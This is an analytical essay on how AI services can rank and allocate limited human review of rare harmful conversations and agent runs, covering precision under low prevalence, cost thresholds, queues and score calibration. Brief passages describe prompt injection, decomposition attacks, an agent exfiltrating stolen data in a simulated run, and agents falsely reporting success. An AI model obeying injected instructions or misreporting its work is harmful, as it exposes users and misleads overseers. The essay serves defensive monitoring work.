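# Allocating limited human review over rare harmful events in AI deployments

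## Why rare harm is hard to review

Companies that run AI services employ people to check whether those services are used in ways that break company rules. These reviewers read conversations between users and chatbots, and logs of agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser). They can read only a small part of the total. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). A year later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Social media companies faced the same shortage of reviewers earlier. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers,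 or 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

Hardly any of this traffic is harmful, which makes the reviewers' work harder. On a large service, an automated filter that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand will still flag thousands of them, and reviewers will have to find a few dozen harmful conversations among them.

### What counts as harm

A harmful case here is a conversation or agent run that a careful human reviewer would judge harmful under the service's stated policy. Because policies differ, the same conversation can be a harmful case at one company but not at another.

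Some harm comes from people misusing AI, which can be hard to tell apart from legitimate use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built at Google DeepMind to detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. Misuse also may not show in any single message. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) covers decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. In one of the paper's simulated runs, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A reviewer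 who read only the first dozen messages would miss all of this. Because long runs take longer to review, it can make sense to measure reviewers' work in minutes as well as in cases.

Other harm comes from the model misbehaving without being asked to. In a mild form, an agent reports that a job is done when it has failed, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success. More serious forms seem to be very rare. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs over five months, and that about 1,000 runs, fewer than one in 10,000, set off a moderate-severity alert. Many of these alerts occurred because staff had provoked the agent on purpose, and no run set off an alert at the highest level. These counts exclude any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

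### A running example

A service might have 10,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The prevalence of harm, or the share of conversations that are harmful, is then 0.001%, which is one in 100,000. A classifier gives every conversation a score that rises with the estimated likelihood of harm. The service picks a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it.

Suppose the classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of harmful conversations, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it then flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so the staff receive about 10,090 flags. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%.

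The review budget is the number of cases that people can handle in a given period, which at this service is 500 a day. If reviewers draw 500 flags at random, they find about 4.5 harmful conversations. Some 85 more are in flags that nobody opens, and the classifier missed another 10. Reading all of one day's flags would take 20 days. Without the classifier, reviewers drawing 500 conversations a day at random from all traffic would find an average of 0.005 harmful ones a day, or one every 200 days. The classifier therefore increases the number they find per day by a factor of almost 900, but they still spend more than 99% of their effort on harmless conversations. Opening the highest-scoring flags first should find more harmful conversations than opening flags at random, but recall and the false positive rate at one threshold aren't enough to calculate how many more.

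The two rates in the example are roughly what a good classifier achieves on easy material. A probe is a small classifier that works on the language model's internal activations. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 0.1% of harmless short coding prompts and missed 9.74% of short attacks. On harder material, the same probe flagged 5.37% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and missed 32% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, so the example's rates are optimistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic system that flags 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At the example service, those rates would mean 5,000 and 38,000 flags a day. Anthropic built these classifiers to refuse answers automatically, so people need to review the flags only to check whether the refusals were right.

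### How precision falls with prevalence

Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Out of N cases, πN are harmful, and the classifier flags RπN of those. The remaining (1 − π)N are harmless, and the classifier flags F(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the number of harmful flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) derives the same relation from the ratio of positive to negative cases and notes that precision goes to zero as prevalence does, as long as F is above zero. The table holds the example classifier at 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate and changes only the prevalence of harm in the traffic.

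| Prevalence | Harmful cases a day | Flags a day | Precision | Harmful cases in 500 random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 4,505,000 | 99.9% | 499 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,900 | 90.1% | 450 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 18,990 | 47.4% | 237 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,899 | 8.3% | 41 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 10,090 | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 10,009 | 0.09% | 0.45 |

From the second row down, nearly all conversations are harmless, so the number of false alarms stays close to 10,000 while the number of harmful conversations falls.

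The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of harm among the flags equal the odds of harm in the traffic multiplied by R/F. In the example R/F is 900, so odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 1 to 111. Better recall therefore raises precision very little. Catching all 100 harmful conversations instead of 90 would raise it from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.0009%, or one harmless conversation in 111,000. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing their thresholds, citing how rare real attacks are.

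The base-rate fallacy is judging a piece of evidence by its error rates while forgetting how rare the event is. Some evaluations of language-model monitors now correct for it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a model, recomputes precision at a prevalence of 8%. To pass, a monitor must catch at least 75% of the bad cases with at least 70% precision, and no model in the comparison met both requirements. A monitor that only just passed would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. Harm is much rarer than 8% at the example service, so only about one in 3,700 of that monitor's flags there would point to a harmful event.

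*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* shows the same limit with a more common problem. For the same amount of human review, the paper's detector found four to eight times as many false successes as the strongest language model judge tested. But when it flagged 10% of runs, half of the flags were still false alarms. The other half were real, so at least 5% of all runs were false successes, thousands of times the rate in the example.

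### Accuracy, ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is useless when harm is this rare. The example classifier makes 10,010 mistakes a day, 10,000 false alarms and 10 misses, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A program that never flags anything makes 100 mistakes and scores 99.999%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known case from mammography data in which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, although always answering with the majority class would have scored 97.68%. A learning algorithm that minimises total errors can end up ignoring the rare class for the same reason, so many practitioners rebalance, giving the rare class more influence in training.

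The usual substitute for accuracy is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every score threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. Because each rate is calculated within one class, the curve is the same whether the prevalence of harm is one case in two or one in 100,000. This is convenient when the prevalence is unknown, but it makes the curve misleading for anyone trying to predict what reviewers will find in their queue.

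The example classifier sits at 0.1% on the horizontal axis and 90% on the vertical. The area under straight lines from that point to the two corners is about 0.95, which most readers would consider excellent. On a plot ten centimetres wide, the point is 0.1 millimetres from the left edge. A threshold that produced only 500 flags a day would be within 0.005 millimetres of that edge, and any threshold further right would produce more flags than the staff could read.

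A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds, and it does change with prevalence. Random guessing gives a flat line at a precision equal to the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.00001 in the example. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares the two curves on software that searches for microRNA genes, using a test set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a precision-recall area about twice as high, 0.106. Anyone choosing by ROC area would have picked the program with the lower precision overall. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends the precision-recall curve when flags go straight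 to a person with limited time, as they do on a review team.

Many papers go further and claim that precision-recall area is the better measure whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this is not true in general. Correcting any ranking mistake raises ROC area by the same amount, while precision-recall area rises more for mistakes near the top of the ranking, so the better measure depends on how the scores will be used. The precision-recall curve suits a team with 500 reviews a day because the team can review only the top of the ranking, not because harm is rare. In simulations with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, McDermott and colleagues also found that tuning for precision-recall area favoured the first group, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking within the second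 group worse. A service that tunes this way could get better at catching common scams but worse at catching a rarer, more serious harm.

Precision measured on a benchmark means little unless harm is as common in the benchmark as in real traffic, and benchmarks deliberately include a lot of harm. The main set of decomposition attacks from Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful runs and 583 harmless ones. They therefore avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. This is sounder, but a 10% false positive rate at the example service means a million false alarms a day, and the monitor with the best recall at that rate may not be the best one for a review budget of 500. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) proposes measuring recall and the false positive rate on a test set large enough to give reliable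 estimates, then calculating precision for the prevalence expected in deployment. For rare harm, that test set must be very large. A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would raise 0.6 false alarms on average over 583 harmless runs, so a test of that size could not distinguish it from one with three times the false positive rate.

### What the reviews are for

A service wants several things from its 500 daily reviews, and they call for different cases.

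One aim of review is to stop harm that is happening now. To do this, staff should promptly open the cases most likely to be harmful, because a reviewer who reaches the phishing run after message 68 can no longer get the stolen data back.

Managers also want to know how prevalent harm is and whether last month's change to the model made it worse. They cannot tell from the flags alone, because in the example the flags outnumber the harmful conversations a hundred to one and do not include the 10 missed conversations. False flags also distort estimates when harm is less rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a policy, about half of all detections by a labeller with a 0.1% false positive rate are false. Their system at Pinterest uses classifier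 scores only to set each item's chance of being sampled, and then corrects the estimate for those chances. Plain random sampling would need 200 days to find one harmful conversation in the example, so estimating prevalence from few labels requires specialised methods.

The third use of a review is to provide a label for training the classifier. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, a human decision settles the post at hand and also improves the automated decisions on later posts, and the classifier learns only from posts that people review. If staff review only high-scoring cases, the classifier gets no correction on the kinds of harm it scores low. The most useful labels may come from cases where the classifier's estimate is still uncertain, which aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be harmful. Lykouris and Weng show that a rule based only on the benefit of reviewing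 the present post wastes capacity, and they add a priority queue of at most one post for cases that people review mainly for their labels.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models combines some of these aims. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company tunes its first layer of probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. It also passes a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the next layer, a language model, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. At the example service, such a sample would hold about 500,000 conversations a day and, on average, one harmful conversation every two days. 500 human reviews would cover a thousandth of a day's sample.

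## Choosing which cases people review

A review takes staff time and sometimes ends in a mistake, so a case is worth reviewing only if it is likely enough to be harmful. The probability required depends on what the service gains by catching harm and on how scarce reviewers are. It is easiest to calculate for a service that can hire another reviewer whenever a review is worth more than it costs.

### The threshold when reviewers are unlimited

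Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, B the benefit of catching a harmful case, and C the cost of a review. Reviewers make mistakes, so let r be the share of harmful cases they recognise and f the share of harmless cases they wrongly judge harmful. If they act on a harmless case, for instance by suspending the user's account, the mistake costs D. Opening a case gains rB on average if it is harmful, loses fD on average if it is harmless, and costs C either way:

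expected gain = prB − (1 − p)fD − C

The gain is at least zero, and the review worth doing, when

p ≥ (C + fD) / (rB + fD)

Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes four minutes and costs $2 in wages, catching a harmful conversation is worth $1,000, and punishing a harmless user costs $100. Reviewers recognise 80% of harmful conversations and misjudge 1% of harmless ones. The threshold is then 3/801, or 0.37%. If reviewers made no mistakes, the threshold would be C/B, or 0.2%, so their errors nearly double it. At either threshold, it is worth reviewing many conversations that are almost certainly harmless.

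This is a special case of a formula that Elkan derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for any choice between two actions when the truth is one of two states. Write c(review, harmless) for the cost of reviewing a harmless case, and likewise for the other three combinations. Elkan's threshold is

[c(review, harmless) − c(skip, harmless)] / [c(skip, harmful) + c(review, harmless) − c(skip, harmless) − c(review, harmful)]

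Skipping a harmless case costs nothing, and skipping a harmful one costs B. Reviewing a harmless case costs C + fD. Reviewing a harmful one costs C + (1 − r)B, because reviewers miss some harmful cases. With these four costs, Elkan's formula reduces to the threshold above.

Elkan warns that all four costs must be measured from the same baseline. In a published cost table for German bank loans, refusing a customer who would have repaid cost the bank 1 and refusing one who would have defaulted cost nothing, although the bank keeps the same money either way. A review team makes a similar mistake if it counts a caught scam as a gain of $1,000 and a missed scam as a loss of $1,000. This doubles the difference between catching and missing the scam to $2,000, so the threshold is half what it should be.

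### Ranking when time is limited

The example service can do only 500 reviews a day, which take 2,000 minutes in total. If more than 500 cases pass the cost-based threshold, it should rank them by expected benefit per minute and review them in that order until the time runs out. A case's expected benefit is prB − (1 − p)fD, which is divided by the minutes the case takes to review. The available time then determines the effective threshold, which is the expected benefit per minute of the last case reviewed that day, so it changes when staff are ill or flags surge.

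*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a simulator of Facebook's review queues, similarly aims to get the most value from a fixed supply of reviewer time. It defines the value of a review as the bad experiences the review prevents, relative to its cost and effort. Working down a ranked list isn't quite optimal, because the next case may take longer than the time left. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the exact optimum is a knapsack problem, in which items of different sizes must be packed into a limited space. The ranked list loses less than the value of the first case that doesn't fit, so the loss is small for a team doing hundreds of short reviews.

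If all cases have the same stakes and take the same time to review, the best ranking is by p, the probability that a case is harmful. If a team reviews one case and skips another that is more likely to be harmful, swapping the two raises the expected number of harmful cases found without adding work. Clémençon and Vayatis, in *Ranking the Best Instances*, prove the general result that the best way to pick a fixed share of cases is to take those with the highest probabilities.

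An older result leads to the same ranking. The likelihood ratio of a case is the probability of seeing its features in a harmful case divided by the probability of seeing them in a harmless one. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the rule with the highest recall for a given false positive rate flags every case whose likelihood ratio is above some cut-off. In *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains this as a budgeting problem. Each kind of case added to the flagged set adds some recall and uses up some of the permitted false alarms, so the best set contains the cases that add the most recall per false alarm. A review budget limits all reviews, not just false alarms, but the order is the same because the odds that a case is harmful are its likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds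 of harm in the traffic.

### The example in score bands

The table splits the example's 10,090 daily flags into three bands by score and treats the cases within each band as alike. It gives the value of a review before subtracting wages, using the dollar figures above.

| Band | Cases a day | Harmful | Share harmful | Value of a review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 | 40 | 8% | $63 | $15.77 |
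| Middle | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | $11 | $2.75 |
| Low | 7,590 | 20 | 0.26% | $1.11 | $0.28 |
| Unflagged | 9,989,910 | 10 | 0.0001% | −$1.00 | −$0.25 |

Reviewing the top band uses the whole day's budget. Reviewers see 40 harmful conversations, recognise 32 of them, and wrongly act against about five harmless users. A random draw of 500 flags contains 4.5 harmful conversations on average. Reviewers recognise between three and four of these and still act against about five harmless users, so most of the people they act against have done nothing wrong.

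A 501st review would come from the middle band and prevent $11 of harm, or $2.75 a minute. Economists call the harm that one more minute would prevent the shadow price of a reviewer minute. Wages are only $0.50 a minute, so the service should hire until staff can also read the whole middle band, at 2,500 reviews a day. Hiring beyond that is not worthwhile, because a minute spent on the low band prevents only $0.28 of harm, less than the wage. The shadow price also connects the two kinds of threshold. Replacing the $2 wage cost with $11 in the formula for unlimited reviewers raises the threshold from 0.37% to 1.5%, which is the share of middle-band cases that are harmful.

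All of this depends on the classifier separating the top band from the rest. Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem*, give an example with 1,000 hospital visitors, 100 of them infected, and 100 test kits. One classifier picks out 200 people, 80 of them infected, but gives all 200 the same probability, so the hospital has to draw 100 at random and expects to find 40 infections. A second classifier picks out only 80 people, 60 of them infected. If a missed infection costs $19 and a false alarm costs $1, the first classifier is cheaper when kits are unlimited, at $500 against $780. With only 100 kits, the first costs $1,200 and the second still costs $780. In medicine, Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate the "realized" net benefit that a model can still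 deliver when beds or staff are limited. A review team choosing between classifiers should likewise compare how many harmful cases each one puts in its top 500.

### Severe harm and long cases

Harms differ in severity, so the flag most likely to be harmful should not always be reviewed first. Suppose catching a likely scam is worth $1,000, and catching someone who wants help attacking a hospital's computers is worth $50,000. Reviewing a flag with an 8% chance of being the scam is worth $63. Reviewing a flag with a 0.5% chance of being the attack is worth $199, so it should come first even though it is 16 times less likely to be harmful. But if the possible attack is a long agent run that takes 20 minutes to read, reviewing it is worth about $10 per minute, compared with $16 for the scam, so the scam should come first.

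If reviewers were unlimited, the same differences would give each kind of case its own threshold for review. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this approach for costs that vary by record. For a four-minute review of a possible attack, the threshold is 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000, which is still 75 times the rate of harm among unflagged conversations. This calculation leaves out the value of a review as a training label.

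### When the assumptions fail

The cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 8% of the cases given a probability of 8% are harmful. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a calibrated score can replace the unknown true probability in such a threshold rule. An uncalibrated score can only rank cases, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes. Ranking is enough when one classifier covers one kind of harm and all reviews take the same time, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same top 500. But if a team merges the flags from a scam classifier and a cyberattack classifier into one list, cases from a classifier that overstates its probabilities displace cases from the other. Checking calibration also takes many reviews when harm is rare. Estimating the low band's 0.26% harm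 rate with a standard error of a quarter of that rate requires about 16 harmful cases. Finding them takes about 6,000 reviews, or 12 days of the review budget.

A service has to estimate the costs as well as the probabilities, as Elkan pointed out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001). If catching a harmful conversation were worth $200 instead of $1,000, the threshold for unlimited reviewers would be 1.9% and the middle band would no longer be worth reading. An error like this matters less under a fixed budget, because valuing every harm at a fifth of its true worth leaves the order of the list almost unchanged, and the team still reads the top band. Errors in the relative severity of harms do change the order, so a team should focus on relative severity when estimating costs.

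The ranking also treats cases as independent, although many come from the same account. For example, one user might have ten flagged conversations, each with a 1.5% chance of being harmful. If the conversations are unrelated, reviewing them all takes 40 minutes. If they are copies of one message, they are all harmful or all harmless, so a single four-minute review is enough. The expected number of harmful conversations is 0.15 either way, but the copies take a tenth of the time to review. Makhijani and colleagues describe a similar problem at Facebook, where two users reporting the same post at different times create two review jobs. A team can avoid this duplicate work by grouping related flags before ranking them.

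Prevalence changes as well. If harm becomes twice as common and nothing else changes, the odds for every case double, and a conversation that the classifier puts at 8% has a 15% chance of being harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 on the old scores should then fall to 0.33, by the rule in *Classifier Calibration* (2021). This kind of change leaves the order of the list the same, but a new kind of attack may not, because the classifier can score it low however common it becomes.

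Finally, the ranking applies only if nothing happens to a case unless a person opens it. Many platforms let software act alone on the clearest cases, and Lykouris and Weng build this into their model of content moderation. With the example's costs, blocking without a review costs less on average than leaving the case alone once p passes 100/1,100, or about 9%. A perfect review saves the most at that point, about $91 on average, because even the better automatic decision loses that much. At 50% the review saves an average of $50 in wrongful blocks, and at 90% only $10. A service that blocks automatically should therefore send people the cases its software is unsure about, because ranking by risk alone would waste reviews on cases that are almost certainly harmful.

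### Backlogs and delay

The example service receives 10,090 flags a day and clears 500, so its backlog grows by 9,590 a day. After 30 days it has 287,700 unread flags, or 575 days of work. If reviewers always take the oldest flag, a conversation flagged on day 30 waits more than a year and a half.

If reviewers take the newest flag first, they see recent cases but ignore the risk scores. They open about 4.5 harmful conversations a day, and older flags go unreviewed. If they take the highest-risk flag first, they open 40 harmful conversations a day. Some of those will have waited for hours, for example overnight, but newest-first would prevent more harm only if the wait removed nearly 90% of the benefit of catching them.

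Another weakness of ranking purely by risk is that a case's score does not fall once the harm is over. A phishing run that stole its data yesterday can rank above one that is still drafting its first email. The ranking should count as benefit only the harm that a review can still prevent.

The team also cannot plan for exactly 500 top-band cases a day with exactly 500 reviews, because cases arrive unevenly and a fully booked team has no slack to catch up. In one of Makhijani and colleagues' simulations, moving a queue to a different office raised the share of reviewers' time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. The researchers also simulated a priority score that adds a waiting-time term to the estimated risk. Giving that term more weight reduced missed deadlines but made urgent cases wait longer.

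Reviewers can sometimes prevent more harm by letting a case wait. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies social media posts, which do harm in proportion to their views. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of a violation, and Meta by that probability multiplied by recent views. Another method multiplies it by predicted future views. In the paper's example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and staff can review one item per period. The text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period, then has an even chance of stopping or doing 6 units in each of the next four. Reviewing every new video prevents 15 units of harm per period on average. Reviewing the previous period's video if it is still doing harm, and the new text post otherwise, prevents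 17.

Gocmen and colleagues' algorithm puts a price on each review, much like the shadow price above, and compares reviewing now with waiting for more information. In simulations with the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, a simplified version cut views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with existing methods, or matched the two better existing methods with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The simulations drew violation probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the videos broke the rules, and the savings might be quite different where harm is rare. Waiting is also riskier with an AI agent, because it can do all its damage in one step.

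A fixed score threshold adds to backlogs because it doesn't adjust to reviewers' workload. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a case to reviewers only if the expected loss avoided by reviewing it is greater than the delay this would impose on other cases, which they estimate from the number of similar cases already waiting. The threshold for review therefore rises and falls with the backlog.

Delays in review can also hurt harmless users. *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022), a study of how Meta plans its reviewing capacity, notes that long waits for review hurt both the creators and the audience of posts that break no rules. The harm is greater if a service suspends accounts until someone reviews the flag. Under highest-risk-first, the example service would leave about 9,540 harmless conversations unread every day, and their users would stay locked out unless the suspensions expired.

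## What resampling and class weighting do to a classifier's scores

The thresholds and rankings above depend on p, the probability that a case is harmful. Many classifiers for rare events don't output p, because their developers rebalanced the training data to give the rare class more influence. Rebalancing raises the scores, but a team can often calculate the increase and undo it.

### Three ways to rebalance

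Suppose the example service has correct labels for one full day of traffic, which contains 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its developers want the two classes to count equally.

Random undersampling keeps every harmful conversation and a random share b of the harmless ones. With 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 harmless ones, keeping equal numbers of each requires b = 100/9,999,900, or about 0.00001, which leaves only 200 conversations to train on.

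Random oversampling keeps every conversation and copies harmful ones at random until the classes match. Each harmful conversation then appears about 99,999 times, and the training set grows to almost 20 million conversations without containing anything new. SMOTE adds synthetic examples by interpolating between rare ones instead of copying them.

Class weighting leaves the data alone and changes the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, write the weighted loss in this form:

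L = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is one example, yᵢ is its label, f is the classifier, ℓ is the loss on that example, and w(yᵢ) is the weight of its class. Developers usually make the weight inversely proportional to the class's frequency. In the example, harmful conversations get a weight of 99,999 and harmless ones a weight of 1.

The three methods are equivalent on average. Let L₁ be a classifier's average loss on harmful conversations and L₀ its average loss on harmless ones. Ordinary training minimises 100L₁ + 9,999,900L₀. Oversampling and weighting multiply the first term by 99,999, and undersampling multiplies the second by b. In each case the two terms end up with equal multipliers, and scaling the whole loss doesn't change which classifier minimises it. All three methods therefore train the classifier as if half of all conversations were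 harmful.

### How the odds change

Consider all the conversations that share a given set of features, and let p be the share of them that are harmful. Undersampling keeps all the harmful ones and a share b of the rest, so for every p harmful conversations it keeps b(1 − p) harmless ones. A classifier that learned this reduced set perfectly would output

q = p / (p + b(1 − p))

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this from Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

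q / (1 − q) = (1/b) × p / (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = bq / (bq + 1 − q)

In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derive the relation between the two probabilities for both oversampling and undersampling, and propose a plug-in correction for models trained on balanced data. The same formula applies, with b = 1/k, when developers copy a class k times or weight it by k.

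In the running example, 1/b is about 100,000. A conversation with a true risk of 8% has odds of 0.087. Balancing raises those odds to about 8,700, which is a score of 99.99%. The table shows the same conversion for the average risk in each of the earlier score bands.

| Band | True risk | Score after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8% | 99.99% |
| Middle | 1.5% | 99.93% |
| Low | 0.26% | 99.62% |
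| Unflagged | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

A conversation with the average risk of 0.001% gets a score of 50%, so the usual 50% cut-off flags every conversation that is riskier than average.

### What happens to the review queue

Converting p to q keeps the cases in the same order, so the top 500, the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve don't change.

Resampling and class weighting do cause errors in decisions that depend on the size of the score. The earlier cost-based threshold for a service with unlimited reviewers was 0.37%. Applied to the balanced scores, it would send reviewers every conversation with a true risk above about one in 27 million, which is probably most of the traffic. The equivalent threshold for the balanced scores is 99.73%.

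Workload forecasts based on the balanced scores are also wrong. Calibrated probabilities add up to the expected number of harmful cases. The true risks in the four bands add up to 100 cases a day, but the balanced scores add up to about 919,000.

Balanced scores can even change the order of the queue if the team ranks cases by benefit per minute. Suppose a top-band case takes eight minutes to review and a middle-band case takes four. With the earlier dollar values, the top-band case is worth $7.88 a minute and the middle-band case $2.75. On balanced scores, both look almost certain to be harmful and worth about $800, so the middle-band case comes first because it takes less time. A list merged from two classifiers can also be in the wrong order if they were trained on different shares of the harmless cases. A score of 99% means a true risk of 9% if the classifier was trained on one in 1,000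 harmless cases, but 0.1% if it was trained on one in 100,000.

Rounding can also erase the differences between scores. To two decimal places, all three flagged bands score 1.00. A system that stored scores this way would in effect draw its 500 reviews at random from 10,090 flags, and reviewers would open 4.5 harmful conversations a day instead of 40. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids this.

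Developers who want only a yes-or-no answer can choose b to suit the costs. Elkan proves a formula that gives b = t/(1 − t) for a classifier with a 50% cut-off and a target threshold t. With t at 0.37%, developers would keep one harmless conversation in 266, or about 37,600 of them for the service's 100 harmful ones. Keeping equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations would be right only for a threshold of 0.001%. But Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities. Developers can then change the threshold instead of the classifier when wages or the cost of harm change.

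### Correcting the scores

The correction is simplest for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features. Multiplying all odds by a constant changes only the intercept. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain the adjustment for political scientists who study wars. Their data cover 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. If τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ their share in the training sample, then

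corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

For the balanced example, τ is 0.00001 and ȳ is 0.5, so the team subtracts ln(99,999), or about 11.5, from the intercept. The other coefficients don't change.

King and Zeng also describe undoing the sampling during training by weighting events by τ/ȳ and non-events by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). These weights restore the natural proportions, so they work in the opposite direction to class weighting. They use the data slightly less efficiently than the intercept correction, but perform better when the model has the wrong form.

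A team that undersampled its own traffic knows b and doesn't need to know the prevalence of harm, τ. A team whose harmful examples come from months of old investigations has to estimate τ separately. An error in that estimate causes a proportional error in the corrected odds, so if harm is twice as common as the team believes, the corrected odds are half what they should be.

Even without resampling, logistic regression slightly underestimates the probability of rare events when there are few of them. In a simple case with one fixed coefficient, King and Zeng approximate the error in the intercept as −1/(2m), where m is the number of events. With 100 harmful conversations, this lowers the estimated odds by only about 0.5%, and with five it lowers them by about 10%. The error depends on how many harmful examples there are, so adding harmless ones doesn't remove it.

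With other models, the correction can magnify small errors. A score of 99.99% on the balanced scale corresponds to a true risk of 9.1%, and a score of 99.98% to 4.8%. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) compares two random forests (models that average many decision trees) that differed only in how many predictors they considered at each split. Their highest scores were 0.984 and 0.952 before the correction for undersampling, and 0.649 and 0.373 after it.

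The alternative is to fit the correction to labelled cases in their natural proportions. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression that predicts harm from the classifier's score, q. But *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) proves that ordinary Platt scaling cannot correct even a perfect model of undersampled data. Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with q, when they rise in a straight line with the log-odds of q. In the example, the slope against q would have to be about six times steeper between the middle and top bands than between the low and middle bands. Using the log-odds of q as the input solves this problem, and Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a flexible curve to it in case the model has errors of its own.

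Fitting any such curve requires harmful cases from a natural sample, which the service lacks. Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, may also fail to reveal a bad fit. Liu (2026) computes it in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* by sorting cases into ten equal score ranges and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each range. If a classifier gave the example's top band a probability of 80% instead of 8%, this average would rise by only 0.000036, because the band holds 500 of the 10,000,000 conversations. A review team should compare predicted and observed rates separately near the top of its queue.

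### What undersampling loses

An exact shift in odds preserves the ranking, but a classifier trained on 200 conversations will estimate that ranking worse than one trained on millions. The estimate worsens most for harmless conversations that look harmful. In the example, about 10,000 of these score above the threshold. After full balancing, the expected number in the training set is 0.1, so the classifier learns almost nothing about telling them apart from harmful ones.

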